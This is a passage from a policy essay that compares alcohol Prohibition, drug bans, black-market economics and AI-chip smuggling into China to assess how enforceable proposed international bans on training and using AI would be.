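To isolate the effect of national Prohibition, the two economists used regressions, which estimate the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They controlled for income, alcohol taxes and the age of the population. They also included the British cirrhosis rate to capture changing attitudes to drink, since Britain had a temperance movement too. Then they simulated what American death rates would have been without the ban, and concluded that Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by about 10–20 per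 cent. The estimate is quite uncertain. Their models showed an average reduction of 12.6 per cent, but individual results ranged from a 30.9 per cent reduction to a 20.8 per cent increase.

Dills and Miron estimate that a 1 per cent change in drinking changes cirrhosis deaths by only 0.4 to 0.7 per cent, so their 10–20 per cent fall in cirrhosis deaths would correspond very roughly to a 14–50 per cent fall in drinking. Warburton's figure and Miron and Zwiebel's figure for the later years both lie in this range, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the range is so wide and the estimates rely on some of the same kinds of statistics.

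Even these reductions in drinking are smaller than economists would expect if alcohol had become several times more expensive, as many accounts claim. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) found a modest effect and thought it possible that Prohibition had even increased drinking. He suggested that drinkers may not have cared much about price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that prices may not have risen much because bootleggers could avoid taxes and regulations cheaply. He found some support in the data for the last explanation.

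### The years just before the ban

Much of the disagreement about Prohibition's effect concerns the years 1917–19. Congress closed the distilleries in 1917 and the breweries in 1918, and it banned all liquor sales from July 1919 as a wartime measure. If these restrictions caused the steep fall in cirrhosis in those years, an estimate that starts in 1920 leaves out much of the effect of banning alcohol.

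Dills and Miron doubt that the wartime laws explain the fall in cirrhosis deaths, though they say they can't rule it out. Congress provided no money to enforce the laws, and people could drink what they had stored. The war and the 1918 flu epidemic also killed many people, some of whom might otherwise have died of cirrhosis.

Law and Marks (2020), in *Did Early Twentieth-Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, found that state prohibition significantly reduced deaths, after correcting for when enforcement began and for counties that were already dry. But their result may depend on poor data. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, checked the county records that Law and Marks used against other sources for a small number of states and found about 75 per cent of the entries wrong. For instance, the records listed all of Ohio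 as dry after an 1883 vote that the courts threw out. It is unclear whether correcting the errors would change Law and Marks's conclusion.

Arrests for drunkenness offer a separate check on how much people drank during Prohibition, because before 1920 they had closely followed recorded drinking. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Dills, Jacobson and Miron used police figures collected by two campaign groups, one for Prohibition and one against it. The larger set covered up to 599 cities. The two sets mostly agreed, which is reassuring because the groups had opposing aims.

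After allowing for other factors, Dills and colleagues found that Prohibition cut arrests for drunkenness by roughly 20–30 per cent in 1920–22 and had about zero effect in 1923–25. Arrests in 1923–25 were still 36–52 per cent below their pre-1918 average, but in the model this gap is due to other factors, such as the tax on spirits and the number of young people in the population. The data stop in 1925, so they don't cover the second half of Prohibition. If the police had become stricter with drunks, the same number of arrests would mean less drinking than before.

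### The public-health case for Prohibition

The historian Jack Blocker defends Prohibition's record in Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, a reprint of his 2006 article. He points out that the law destroyed a large industry. America had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. Cirrhosis deaths, alcoholic psychosis and drunkenness arrests rose again after the first few years, but generally stayed below their 1900–1915 peaks. After repeal, when officials could again estimate drinking from tax records, Americans drank 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol per person each year, less than half the earlier level.

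Jacks and colleagues similarly report that recorded drinking was 37 per cent of its 1910 peak in 1934, reached 58 per cent in 1939, and did not pass the peak until the 1970s. If Prohibition caused most of this, its largest effect may have been on people's drinking habits, which lasted long after repeal.

These figures may overstate how much Prohibition reduced drinking. The records for 1934 cover only legal sales, and some people were still buying from bootleggers. The comparison also starts from an unusually high point, since Blocker himself says that drinking per head rose by nearly a third between 1900 and 1913. The Depression also caused some of the fall. Jacks and colleagues note that cigarette smoking, which no national law prohibited, fell by about 15 per cent per person between 1929 and 1933, which gives a rough idea of the Depression's effect. Even if the Depression cut drinking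 by twice as much as smoking, a substantial fall would remain unexplained.

*What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* concludes that Prohibition does not show that alcohol bans always fail, and that partial bans since then have improved public health with acceptable drawbacks.

### Deaths after repeal

The end of Prohibition provides a better natural experiment than its beginning. In 1933 the states regained power over alcohol, and many let counties or cities decide. Some places allowed sales at once and others stayed dry for years, so researchers can compare areas that had different laws at the same time.

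*Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2021) estimates how repeal affected deaths among babies in their first year. Infant mortality rose by 4.0 per cent in counties that began to allow alcohol sales. It rose by 4.7 per cent in dry counties with a wet neighbour, presumably because people crossed the border to buy drink. Jacks and colleagues estimate that repeal caused 26,960 additional infant deaths, or about 4,500 a year. They have some evidence that heavy drinking during pregnancy was responsible.

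If this is right, the local bans were still keeping alcohol from some people in the 1930s, since otherwise legal sales would have made little difference. This doesn't show that the national ban was equally effective in, for example, New York in 1928. The places that chose to go wet may also have differed from the others in ways that affected infant deaths. The economists' model accounts for fixed differences between counties but not for every difference that changed over time.

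The same team found the opposite effect in cities. Cities that allowed sales had 11.6 per cent fewer deaths from accidents not involving cars, which would mean 3,277 fewer deaths a year. Jacks and colleagues think this was mainly because people stopped poisoning themselves with bootleg alcohol. Bootleggers often redistilled industrial alcohol, and the government required manufacturers to add methanol to it, a poison that is very hard to remove. But the accident figures also include deaths from causes such as falls and drownings, so the link to poisoned alcohol is an inference. Earlier estimates of deaths from poisoned alcohol ranged from 1,600 to 11,700 a year.

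By these estimates, repeal caused about 1,200 more deaths a year than it prevented. *Legalise it* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2021), an earlier summary of the work, also credited repeal with 565 fewer murders a year, which would narrow the gap without closing it. The researchers conclude that repeal was probably bad for public health in the short run. The total leaves out rural adults and people who died of drink years later, but it suggests that a ban can save lives overall even if it makes a product more dangerous to those who still use it.

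### Drug use under a permanent ban

It is much harder to say how far drug bans have reduced drug use, because nobody knows how many people would take heroin or cocaine if shops sold them. The United States has restricted opium and cocaine products since 1914, long before reliable national surveys of drug use began. Most other countries have also joined the international drug control treaties, so there is no large legal market in heroin to compare with the illegal one.

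Even the current level of use is uncertain. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, now causes most American overdose deaths. An official survey estimated that 816,000 Americans used it in 2023, when it killed around 70,000 people, which would mean that about one user in twelve died that year. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, think the survey greatly underestimates the number of users, partly because many people unknowingly take fentanyl mixed into methamphetamine. They also complain that the government has let its monitoring decline. A programme that interviewed arrested people about drug markets ended in 2013, and in 2017 the US Drug Enforcement Administration stopped giving outside researchers detailed data on price and purity.

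Researchers can study how deaths change when drugs become harder to get under an existing ban. Fentanyl is the best recent case. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, report that deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold over fifteen years, to 76,000 in 2023. These deaths then began to fall, which almost nobody had expected. Deaths from all drugs dropped from about 110,000 in the year to June 2023 to about 72,000 in the year to August 2025, and deaths involving fentanyl halved.

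Vangelov and colleagues think a sudden shortage of fentanyl was a major cause of the decline in American opioid deaths. Two of them, Caulkins and Reuter, set out part of the evidence in *What's behind the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?*. The purity of fentanyl powder had risen for several years but fell in the second half of 2023, just as deaths did. Fake pills also contained less fentanyl, and police seized less of it although enforcement was still intense. Reddit posts about a fentanyl "drought" increased. The team suggests, less confidently, that China caused the shortage by acting against companies that made the ingredients.

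Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that lower purity doesn't prove lower supply, since dealers might be selling just as many bags and pills with less fentanyl in each. That would still mean less fentanyl sold in total, so the objection does little to weaken the link between less fentanyl and fewer deaths. But dealers may have diluted their fentanyl for some reason other than a shortage. Filter is right that Reddit users are a poor sample of fentanyl users. The timing is also a problem for the claim about China, because critics doubt that China took effective action before deaths began to fall in mid-2023.

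Other explanations also have problems. Naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, went on sale without prescription in March 2023, but an early study found that only about 9 per cent of pharmacies stocked it. Ambulance crews were also attending fewer overdoses, so Midgette and Reuter think people were overdosing less often rather than surviving more often. New rules let more doctors prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, but the number of patients hardly changed.

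Xylazine, an animal tranquilliser that dealers mix with fentanyl, may have helped by accident because it causes severe wounds. In one set of interviews, 46 of 52 people who had recently survived an overdose said they used less, changed how they took drugs or stopped. Midgette and Reuter also considered whether so many users had died that fewer remained to overdose, but found little evidence for this.

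Reuter is on the supply-shock team, but he and Midgette still call the decline "largely a puzzle" and expect a mixture of causes to explain it. They are more cautious than the University of Maryland's news release, *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop*, which said that a supply disruption had likely driven the fall, rather than changes in domestic treatment or prevention. *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations* (Singer, 2026) also treats a supply shock as one of several possible contributors.

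Past shortages often ended quickly. Filter cites American restrictions on methamphetamine ingredients in the 2000s, which reduced harm for some months before the drug came back stronger. Reuter told Filter he was confident that a fair reading of the research would show substantial benefits from Australia's heroin shortage of 2000, even though people took more methamphetamine immediately afterward. He said he had not followed recent commentary on the shortage.

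The fentanyl trade was illegal both while deaths rose 25-fold and while they halved. So even if the supply-shock account is correct, it only describes what happens when a ban starts to restrict supply more, and we can't infer from it how many people would die if the drug were legal.

### How much leakage a ban can tolerate

Critics and defenders of Prohibition could accept the same estimate of how much it reduced drinking and still disagree about whether it worked. Thornton argues in his Cato Institute paper that less drinking would not make Prohibition a success, because the law did so much damage. Even setting that damage aside, we need to know how much evasion a ban can withstand and still achieve its purpose.

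Miron and Zwiebel estimate that drinking in the later Prohibition years was 60–70 per cent of its earlier level. That is poor compliance by most standards, but the reduction would still have prevented a lot of illness. For a ban that a single violation could defeat, the important number is the chance that anyone succeeds in breaking it.

Suppose that ten actors, say companies or governments, secretly try to build a forbidden AI system, and each has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding in any given year. Over ten years that makes 100 yearly attempts, each with a 98 per cent chance of failing. The probability that all of them fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so there is about an 87 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. In general, if each of n attempts has probability p of success, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

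If each actor's yearly chance of success is 0.1 per cent instead, the same calculation gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success over the decade. Both bans would look very effective by the standards of alcohol or drug bans, since nearly every attempt would fail each year, but only the second would probably prevent the catastrophe. The table gives the ten-year chance for different numbers of actors. All the inputs are illustrative.

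| Each actor's chance per year | 1 actor | 10 actors | 1,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

The three AI bans differ in how many actors could violate them, which matters as much as each actor's chance of success. If large training runs need thousands of AI chips, few groups could attempt one secretly, so a training ban would belong towards the left of the table. A use ban on a model with public weights would belong on the right, because thousands of people might have copies. If one person with a copy could cause a catastrophe, the ban would have to prevent almost every violation. If the model mainly helped people commit fraud, the ban could still be useful even if people evaded it as much as they evaded Prohibition. Violating a research ban would not usually be catastrophic in itself, but publishing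 the result could raise everyone else's chance of success.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so that one actor's failure doesn't change the odds that the others will fail. That is probably wrong for AI, because every actor would face the same obstacles. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that chip controls work perfectly and nobody can succeed, and a 50 per cent chance that they have a flaw that gives each actor a 4 per cent chance of success a year. Each actor's average chance is still 2 per cent a year, but the chance of at least one success in ten years falls from 87 to about 49 per cent.

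The formula also assumes that p stays constant, which could make it too optimistic. If better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a dangerous system needs, violations will become easier and p will rise. If p starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every two years, ten actors would have about a 53 per cent chance of at least one success in the first decade, compared with 10 per cent if p stayed constant.

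Even a ban that some people evade can give researchers more time to work on alignment. In the 2 per cent case, it would take about five years on average for somebody to succeed, and in the 0.1 per cent case about a hundred years if nothing else changed. The delay would be worth much less if researchers made little progress, or if the group that eventually succeeded was more reckless than the companies the ban had stopped.

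## Black markets in drink, drugs and AI chips

A black market develops when a ban removes the legal suppliers of something but leaves customers who will pay more for it than before. Illegal sellers have to charge more because they must hide their goods, lose some of them to the police and risk prison. If enough customers accept the higher price, new sellers join the trade.

The people who sell a banned product are seldom the ones who sold it legally. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) point out in *The Market for Illegal Goods* that most legal producers of alcohol left the business after Prohibition began, and that people better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. Illegal sellers also can't ask a court to enforce a contract, so skill in threats and violence becomes a commercial advantage.

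Some of a black market's supply comes from whatever trade remains legal. Mark Thornton reports in his Cato Institute paper that the amount of liquor sold by doctors and hospitals doubled between 1923 and 1931, despite stricter rules. According to Econlib, bootleggers often set up pharmacies or partnered with them.

### What goes into an illegal price

Becker and his co-authors split the price of an illegal good into parts. Suppose a unit costs c to produce and deliver legally. An illegal seller spends a further A per unit on avoiding detection, which includes the cost of using less efficient methods and doing without courts. The police catch a fraction p of the units, confiscate them and impose a penalty worth F on each. If sellers compete until none of them expects to make a profit, the price is:

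P = (c + A + pF) / (1 − p)

The formula divides by 1 − p because the units that get through have to pay for the ones that don't.

For example, suppose a bottle costs $1 to supply legally and bootleggers spend another $1 hiding it. The police seize one bottle in five, and the penalty is $2 for each bottle seized. The price is (1 + 1 + 0.4) / 0.8, or $3. A bootlegger makes $1 on every bottle that gets through and loses $4 on every bottle seized, so he breaks even on average.

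The large profits of successful smugglers partly compensate for the risk of being caught, so they don't show that enforcement is useless. In the model, a harsher penalty increases the profits of the sellers who escape it, because it raises the price for everyone.

### When enforcement makes the trade bigger

The effect of a higher price depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. An elasticity of −0.5 means a 1 per cent price increase reduces the quantity sold by about 0.5 per cent. If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price P, the quantity sold is proportional to P^ε and sellers' revenue is proportional to P^(1+ε). The table shows what happens when a ban triples the price, as in the example.

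| Elasticity | Change in quantity | Change in sellers' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −42% | +73% |
| −1 | −67% | None |
| −1.5 | −81% | −42% |

In the first row, the ban reduces consumption a good deal, but customers spend more in total. Since competing sellers make no profit on average, all the extra money covers the costs of the illegal trade, such as hiding places, lost shipments and years in prison. Further enforcement reduces consumption again and draws more resources into the trade. In the last row, enforcement shrinks both consumption and the trade.

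Becker and colleagues think the first row is closer to the truth for illegal drugs. Most estimates of the elasticity are around −0.5, though Becker and colleagues call none of them reliable, and addicts probably respond more to price in the long run. Alcohol may have been similar, since Thornton reports that Americans spent more on it each year during Prohibition than before.

They calculate that, with an elasticity of −0.5, a war on drugs is worthwhile only if the harm drugs do to society is more than twice their value to users. They also argue that a government could often reduce drug use further by legalizing drugs and taxing them heavily. If the tax left legal drugs slightly cheaper than illegal ones, illegal sellers would lose their customers.

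If MIRI's drafters are right about the danger of superintelligence, neither result is a strong argument against banning it. The harm would be far more than twice the value to users, and a tax would still let anyone who could afford it build the system. The results matter more for a ban on using ordinary AI models, where the harm is smaller and some illegal use is tolerable.

### South Africa's cigarette ban

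A black market can grow quickly if smugglers are already in business. South Africa banned the sale of tobacco on 27 March 2020, as part of its Covid lockdown, and lifted the ban in mid-August. Illegal cigarettes were already a large part of the market, mainly because their sellers avoided tax. When shops stopped selling cigarettes, these sellers already had stock and customers. Prices rose to several times their old level, but most smokers kept buying.

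The ban lasted less than five months, so it is weak evidence on whether a permanent one would have persuaded more people to quit. But it suggests that the state of the illegal trade when a ban begins matters a lot. South Africa's cigarette smugglers only had to expand an existing trade, whereas American bootleggers had to build much of theirs after 1920.

### The iron law of prohibition

Richard Cowan, an American campaigner against drug laws, argued that the more intensely police enforce a ban, the more potent the banned substance becomes. He called this the iron law of prohibition.

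The reasoning is that weaker drinks are bulkier for the same amount of alcohol. A litre of beer at 5 per cent contains 50 millilitres of alcohol, and a litre of whisky at 40 per cent contains 400. If it costs a bootlegger an extra dollar to hide and move a litre of any drink, the ban adds 2 cents per millilitre of alcohol in beer but only a quarter of a cent in whisky. Whisky becomes the cheaper way to get drunk, even for people who prefer beer.

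Prices under Prohibition fit this well. Thornton cites figures from Irving Fisher, an economist who supported the ban, in which the price of beer rose by more than 700 per cent, brandy by 433 per cent and spirits by 270 per cent. Before the ban, Americans spent about as much on beer as on spirits, but the illegal trade sold mostly spirits and fortified wine. By most estimates, drinks during Prohibition were at least one and a half times as strong as those sold before or after. Drinks became weaker again after repeal, which makes it less likely that tastes had simply changed.

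However, the iron law applies mainly to goods that have to be transported. Thornton notes that people kept making beer at home, where nobody had to smuggle it past the police.

Fentanyl is the most common modern example. It is so much stronger than heroin that a small parcel can supply many people, which attracts smugglers. But the United States had been enforcing its heroin ban for decades before fentanyl took over in the 2010s, so enforcement alone can't explain the timing. Fentanyl is also cheap to make and needs no poppy fields, so dealers might have switched to it even if the police had been less active.

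The recent shortage is also hard to reconcile with the iron law. If Vangelov and colleagues are right that fentanyl became scarce in 2023, the law would seem to predict stronger drugs, but street powder and pills became weaker. Perhaps both effects occur at different points in the trade. A smuggler wants the most concentrated product, while a dealer who can't get enough of it dilutes what he has.

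Legal products can also become stronger. Cannabis shops in American states that have legalized the drug sell very potent extracts because customers want them. So a drug's strength alone doesn't show that a ban made it strong.

### Murder and poisoned drink

Thornton argues that Prohibition made America more violent. He reports that the homicide rate in large cities rose from 5.6 per 100,000 people in the first decade of the century to 8.4 in the second and 10 in the 1920s. He describes the rise from 5.6 to 10 as a 78 per cent increase over the period before Prohibition. Econlib repeats the 78 per cent figure but compares the 1920s with the decade immediately before, when the increase was only from 8.4 to 10, or 19 per cent.

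Nearly two-thirds of the rise therefore came before the national ban. Thornton attributes the earlier part to the Harrison Act, state alcohol bans and wartime restrictions, which would make it an effect of prohibition in a broader sense. He may be right, but many of the state laws were weak, and much else changed in American cities between 1900 and 1920.

He also cites a study of thirty cities in which crime rose 24 per cent between 1920 and 1921. Prohibition was in force for nearly all of both years, so the increase is from its first year to its second. The economy was also in a severe slump.

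Better evidence comes from what happened after repeal. Thornton points out that the national homicide rate rose from about 6 per 100,000 before Prohibition to nearly 10 in 1933, then fell through the rest of the decade. Part of the rise reflects changes in reporting, because the early figures left out states that did not yet report deaths to the federal government, including some of the most violent. The fall doesn't have this problem, and it fits the drop in murders that Jacks and his co-authors attributed to repeal. Prohibition probably did increase murder, but by less than the popular figures imply.

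Illegal drink was also more dangerous. Thornton quotes a count of 4,154 deaths from poisoned liquor in 1925, up from 1,064 in 1920, while Econlib puts the toll at roughly 1,000 a year. Bootleggers had little to lose by selling bad liquor, since their customers could hardly sue them. But the government could have prevented some of the deaths without ending the ban, by no longer requiring manufacturers to add methanol to industrial alcohol.

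### The trade in smuggled AI chips

AI chips already have a black market. The United States has banned the export of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly because of their military uses. The ban is the nearest thing to a test of whether governments can keep AI chips away from people who badly want them. It is not a ban on AI itself, since anyone in America can buy the chips and Chinese companies may train whatever they like.

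The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington guessed in 2023 that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Chinese buyers want these chips because they perform better, are in larger supply and have more mature software than the chips they can get legally.

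*Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. It puts the total by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch's researchers reached this figure in two ways. First, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legal customers, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling, they got a median of about 530,000. Then they estimated the number of dealers inside China and how much each sold, and got about 700,000.

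The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but both depend on guesswork. The first assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, a figure the researchers based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are discovered. If most cases have already been discovered, the true total could be close to 300,000.

The cases on Epoch's list range from one involving a student with six chips to two that together account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged total. In one of those two, American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion. They did not charge the company. A contractor has since pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean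 cloud company whose data centres reportedly hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it bought, though nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China.

Prosecutions have become more frequent. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026, and that on 1 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a Californian businessman accused of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. He could get up to 20 years, but sentences can be much lighter. Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, describes a sentence of a year and a day.

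### What the price of a server shows

Prices reveal more about the effect of enforcement than arrests do. Nvidia's best chips usually come in servers of eight, and reporters have tracked their prices in China. In 2025 the Financial Times found servers with the B200 chip selling there for about 50 per cent more than in America, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. Later reports put the price of a server with the newer B300 chip at $1 million (Reuters, in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*), $1.1 million (the Financial Times, in Thubron, *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*) and $3 million (the South China Morning Post, in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market*, 2026).

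| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About $570,000 | About $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | About $1 million | About $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | Over $1.1 million | $400,000–550,000 | 2–2.8 |
| Late November 2026 | About $3 million | $500,000–1.2 million | 2.5–6 |

Prices like these suggest that the controls have begun to work, though people often cite them as proof of failure. If smugglers could bring in as many servers as people wanted, competition would keep the Chinese price close to the American one, as it apparently did in late 2025. Prices rose in early 2026 after the Super Micro prosecution frightened suppliers, but enforcement doesn't explain the whole rise. Demand was also growing because Chinese AI companies were serving far more users.

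The sharpest increase came after the US government closed a legal alternative. Chinese companies had been renting chips in foreign data centres, often in Southeast Asia. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) quotes an investor explaining that the controls restricted "where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required data centres to get American approval before giving Chinese AI companies access to large groups of advanced chips. Nvidia also asked its partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*.

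This made the chips scarce in China and plentiful elsewhere. Some data centre owners who had been renting to Chinese customers began selling their B300s, and *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands came onto the market. The wider the price gap between China and other markets, the more a smuggler can earn by moving a server into China.

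Ignoring other costs, a smuggler who sells servers at a 50 per cent premium could lose one in three and still break even. If he buys servers for $550,000 and sells them for $3 million, he could lose four in five. Stricter enforcement therefore creates some of the incentive to evade it, as the economic model predicts.

Buyers seem to have a price limit. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post investigation, quotes a dealer in Shenzhen who had sold B300 servers for $2 million two months earlier. He said prices rise when the Americans restrict supply, but beyond a certain point demand falls very low, which is bad for business.

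But Freedom Bunker calculates that $3 million would rent an equivalent server in the United States for about six years, so anyone who pays that price must have few alternatives. We also don't know how many people pay it. The November figures are mostly asking prices, and people in the trade told reporters that many online sellers were middlemen or scammers.

### Buyers who need thousands of chips

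A ban on training leading AI models should be easier to enforce than Prohibition. Training such a model takes thousands of working chips in one place, while a drinker in 1925 needed only one bottle from one bootlegger, and the police had little chance of noticing. But the chip trade suggests that smugglers can already handle large enough quantities to matter.

One dealer told the New York Times about a single order for 2,000 chips, according to Epoch AI. If those were H100s, they could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in under a week, while sixteen H100s would take about two years. Epoch's figures imply that a B200 has about the computing power of two and a half H100s, so a single server with eight B200s would be too powerful to stay unmonitored under the draft.

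Not every buyer wants to train a leading model. In *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*, Thubron describes about 500 attempts by Chinese military units to buy Nvidia products between 2019 and 2025, many for just one server. A single server would be useless for training a leading model from scratch, but it could adapt or run an existing one.

The market for smuggled chips also differs from that for illegal whisky because most large buyers are companies with a lot to lose. The Standard reports that many Chinese technology companies avoid owning banned Nvidia hardware directly because they fear American sanctions. Large orders also attract attention. An order worth $120 million was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff, although Epoch still counts its 2,400 chips as smuggled. Nvidia doesn't support smuggled servers, so owners rely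 on independent repairers, but faulty servers don't kill people as methanol in illegal alcohol did.

The chip trade also shows little sign of the violence that came with bootlegging, probably in part because selling the chips is legal in China, so the buyer and seller are breaking American law but not Chinese law. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* describes a reporter getting a quote at an electronics market by asking around.

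This limits what we can learn from the trade about a training ban. If China joined an international ban and enforced it, smuggling would probably fall, because dealers could no longer sell openly and Chinese police would look for large clusters instead of ignoring them. If China stayed out, or joined and cheated, the present trade would be a reasonable guide, except that a government buying chips for itself would have more money than most of today's customers and would not fear prison.

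Chip smugglers would also already be in business when a ban began, as cigarette smugglers were in South Africa. MIRI's plan requires governments to find every large cluster of AI chips, but Epoch's central estimate is that China already has smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, and their owners have reasons to hide where they came from.

### Italy's ChatGPT block

A ban on using AI would create a different kind of black market, one that may involve no smuggling. In a small example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI on 31 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks.

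The order applied to one company, which obeyed it, and Italians who still used ChatGPT broke no law. Many kept using it through VPNs, widely available services that make a connection appear to come from another country. They didn't need an illegal supplier because the chatbot was still running in other countries.

ChatGPT was free and evading the block cost little, so the price of using it hardly rose. The block mainly inconvenienced people. That may deter casual users, but it wouldn't stop those with a strong reason to continue, whom a use ban would most need to stop. An international ban could stop people from getting access through other countries, except to models whose weights are already public.

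### Efficient algorithms and strong whisky

Sceptics who expect a ban to push researchers towards methods that need fewer chips are in effect predicting that the iron law of prohibition will apply to AI. People evading the ban would prefer small clusters because they are easier to hide, just as bootleggers preferred whisky because it was easier to hide than the same amount of alcohol in beer.

Chip smugglers already show something like this preference. Epoch AI estimates that about half the chips smuggled into China in 2025 were B200s or B300s, which provide much more computing power per chip than older models. But legal buyers also want these chips most, so the smugglers' preference may have little to do with how easy the chips are to hide.

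The comparison is weaker for algorithms. A bootlegger could switch from beer to whisky immediately because people had known how to distil alcohol for centuries, but an AI developer has to discover a more efficient algorithm before using it. Even without a ban, developers have a strong reason to look for one, since computing power is among their largest costs. This is why the compute needed for a given ability has been falling so quickly while large training runs are legal. A ban might slow the search, because researchers need a lot of computing power to test new ideas and fewer companies would pay for the work.

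A black market in AI would also be worse because a better algorithm only has to be discovered once before anyone who learns of it can use it, whereas every bottle of illegal whisky had to be distilled and smuggled separately. Even if a ban halved the number of people looking for one, a single success could make the limit on compute much less effective. MIRI's proposal includes a research ban partly for this reason.

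A ban on AI use could have the opposite effect to the iron law of prohibition. The easiest models to hide would be those that run on an ordinary laptop, which at any given time are weaker than those that need a cluster. People evading the ban would often have to settle for a less capable model, whereas beer drinkers who turned to bootleggers usually ended up with something stronger.

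## Bans enforced on a few suppliers

A black market needs someone who can replace the legal suppliers. Governments have therefore often tried to enforce bans at a chokepoint, a stage of supply with few producers that outsiders can't quickly replace or bypass. A stage is a chokepoint if it passes four tests:

1. Few producers carry it out, so officials can watch all of them.
2. A new producer would need a lot of time and money to start.
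3. People who want to evade the ban can't use something else instead.
4. Producers can't easily hide what they are doing.

The third test concerns substitutes that help people evade a ban, such as a different chemical for making the same drug. A legal substitute that satisfies customers reduces evasion, because fewer people will pay a smuggler.

### Breweries and stills

American brewing had become concentrated well before Prohibition. The country had more than 4,000 breweries in the early 1870s but fewer than a third as many by 1916, partly because refrigerated railway wagons let big breweries sell over long distances. The government knew where the breweries were because it had taxed them for decades. Under Prohibition, legal brewing of full-strength beer soon stopped. By Blocker's count, the number of distilleries fell by 85 per cent between 1916 and 1926, and most of the survivors made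 industrial alcohol.

Small producers took over. Federal agents seized about 96,000 illegal distilleries, stills and fermenters in 1921 and about 282,000 in 1930, though these totals also depend on how hard the agents looked. Smugglers brought in spirits made lawfully abroad. Miron and Zwiebel estimated that drinking partly recovered over several years, which may be roughly how long the new suppliers needed to establish themselves.

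The big breweries had dominated the market because they could make beer more cheaply than anyone else, but many others knew how to make it. Once the law removed the big firms, their lower costs no longer kept small producers out. A still cost little and fitted in a barn, so alcohol failed the second and fourth tests, though it nearly passed the first.

### The end of Quaaludes

People who favour chokepoints often cite methaqualone, a sedative sold in the United States as Quaalude. American doctors began prescribing it in the mid-1960s as a supposedly non-addictive sleeping pill, and by the late 1970s many teenagers were taking it with alcohol to get high. Frontline's *the quaalude lesson* reports that by 1981 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) ranked it as the most abused drug after marijuana. The agency estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of world production went into the illegal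 trade.

Traffickers in Colombia made counterfeit pills but depended on factories in West Germany, Austria, Hungary and China for the methaqualone powder. Gene Haislip, then the DEA's third-ranking official, travelled to every country with such a factory and persuaded its government to stop the trade. By 1984 the drug had almost disappeared from the American market.

Haislip told Frontline that his agency had beaten the traffickers, but he was describing his own campaign, and other measures took effect at about the same time. According to Points, a blog on the history of alcohol and drugs, the DEA had been lowering the quota for American production every year since the 1970s and cut it to zero in 1981, when the last domestic manufacturer stopped. Congress then banned the drug outright. Thefts from factories and prescriptions from corrupt doctors had also supplied the illegal market, so it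 is hard to tell how much of the decline the diplomacy caused.

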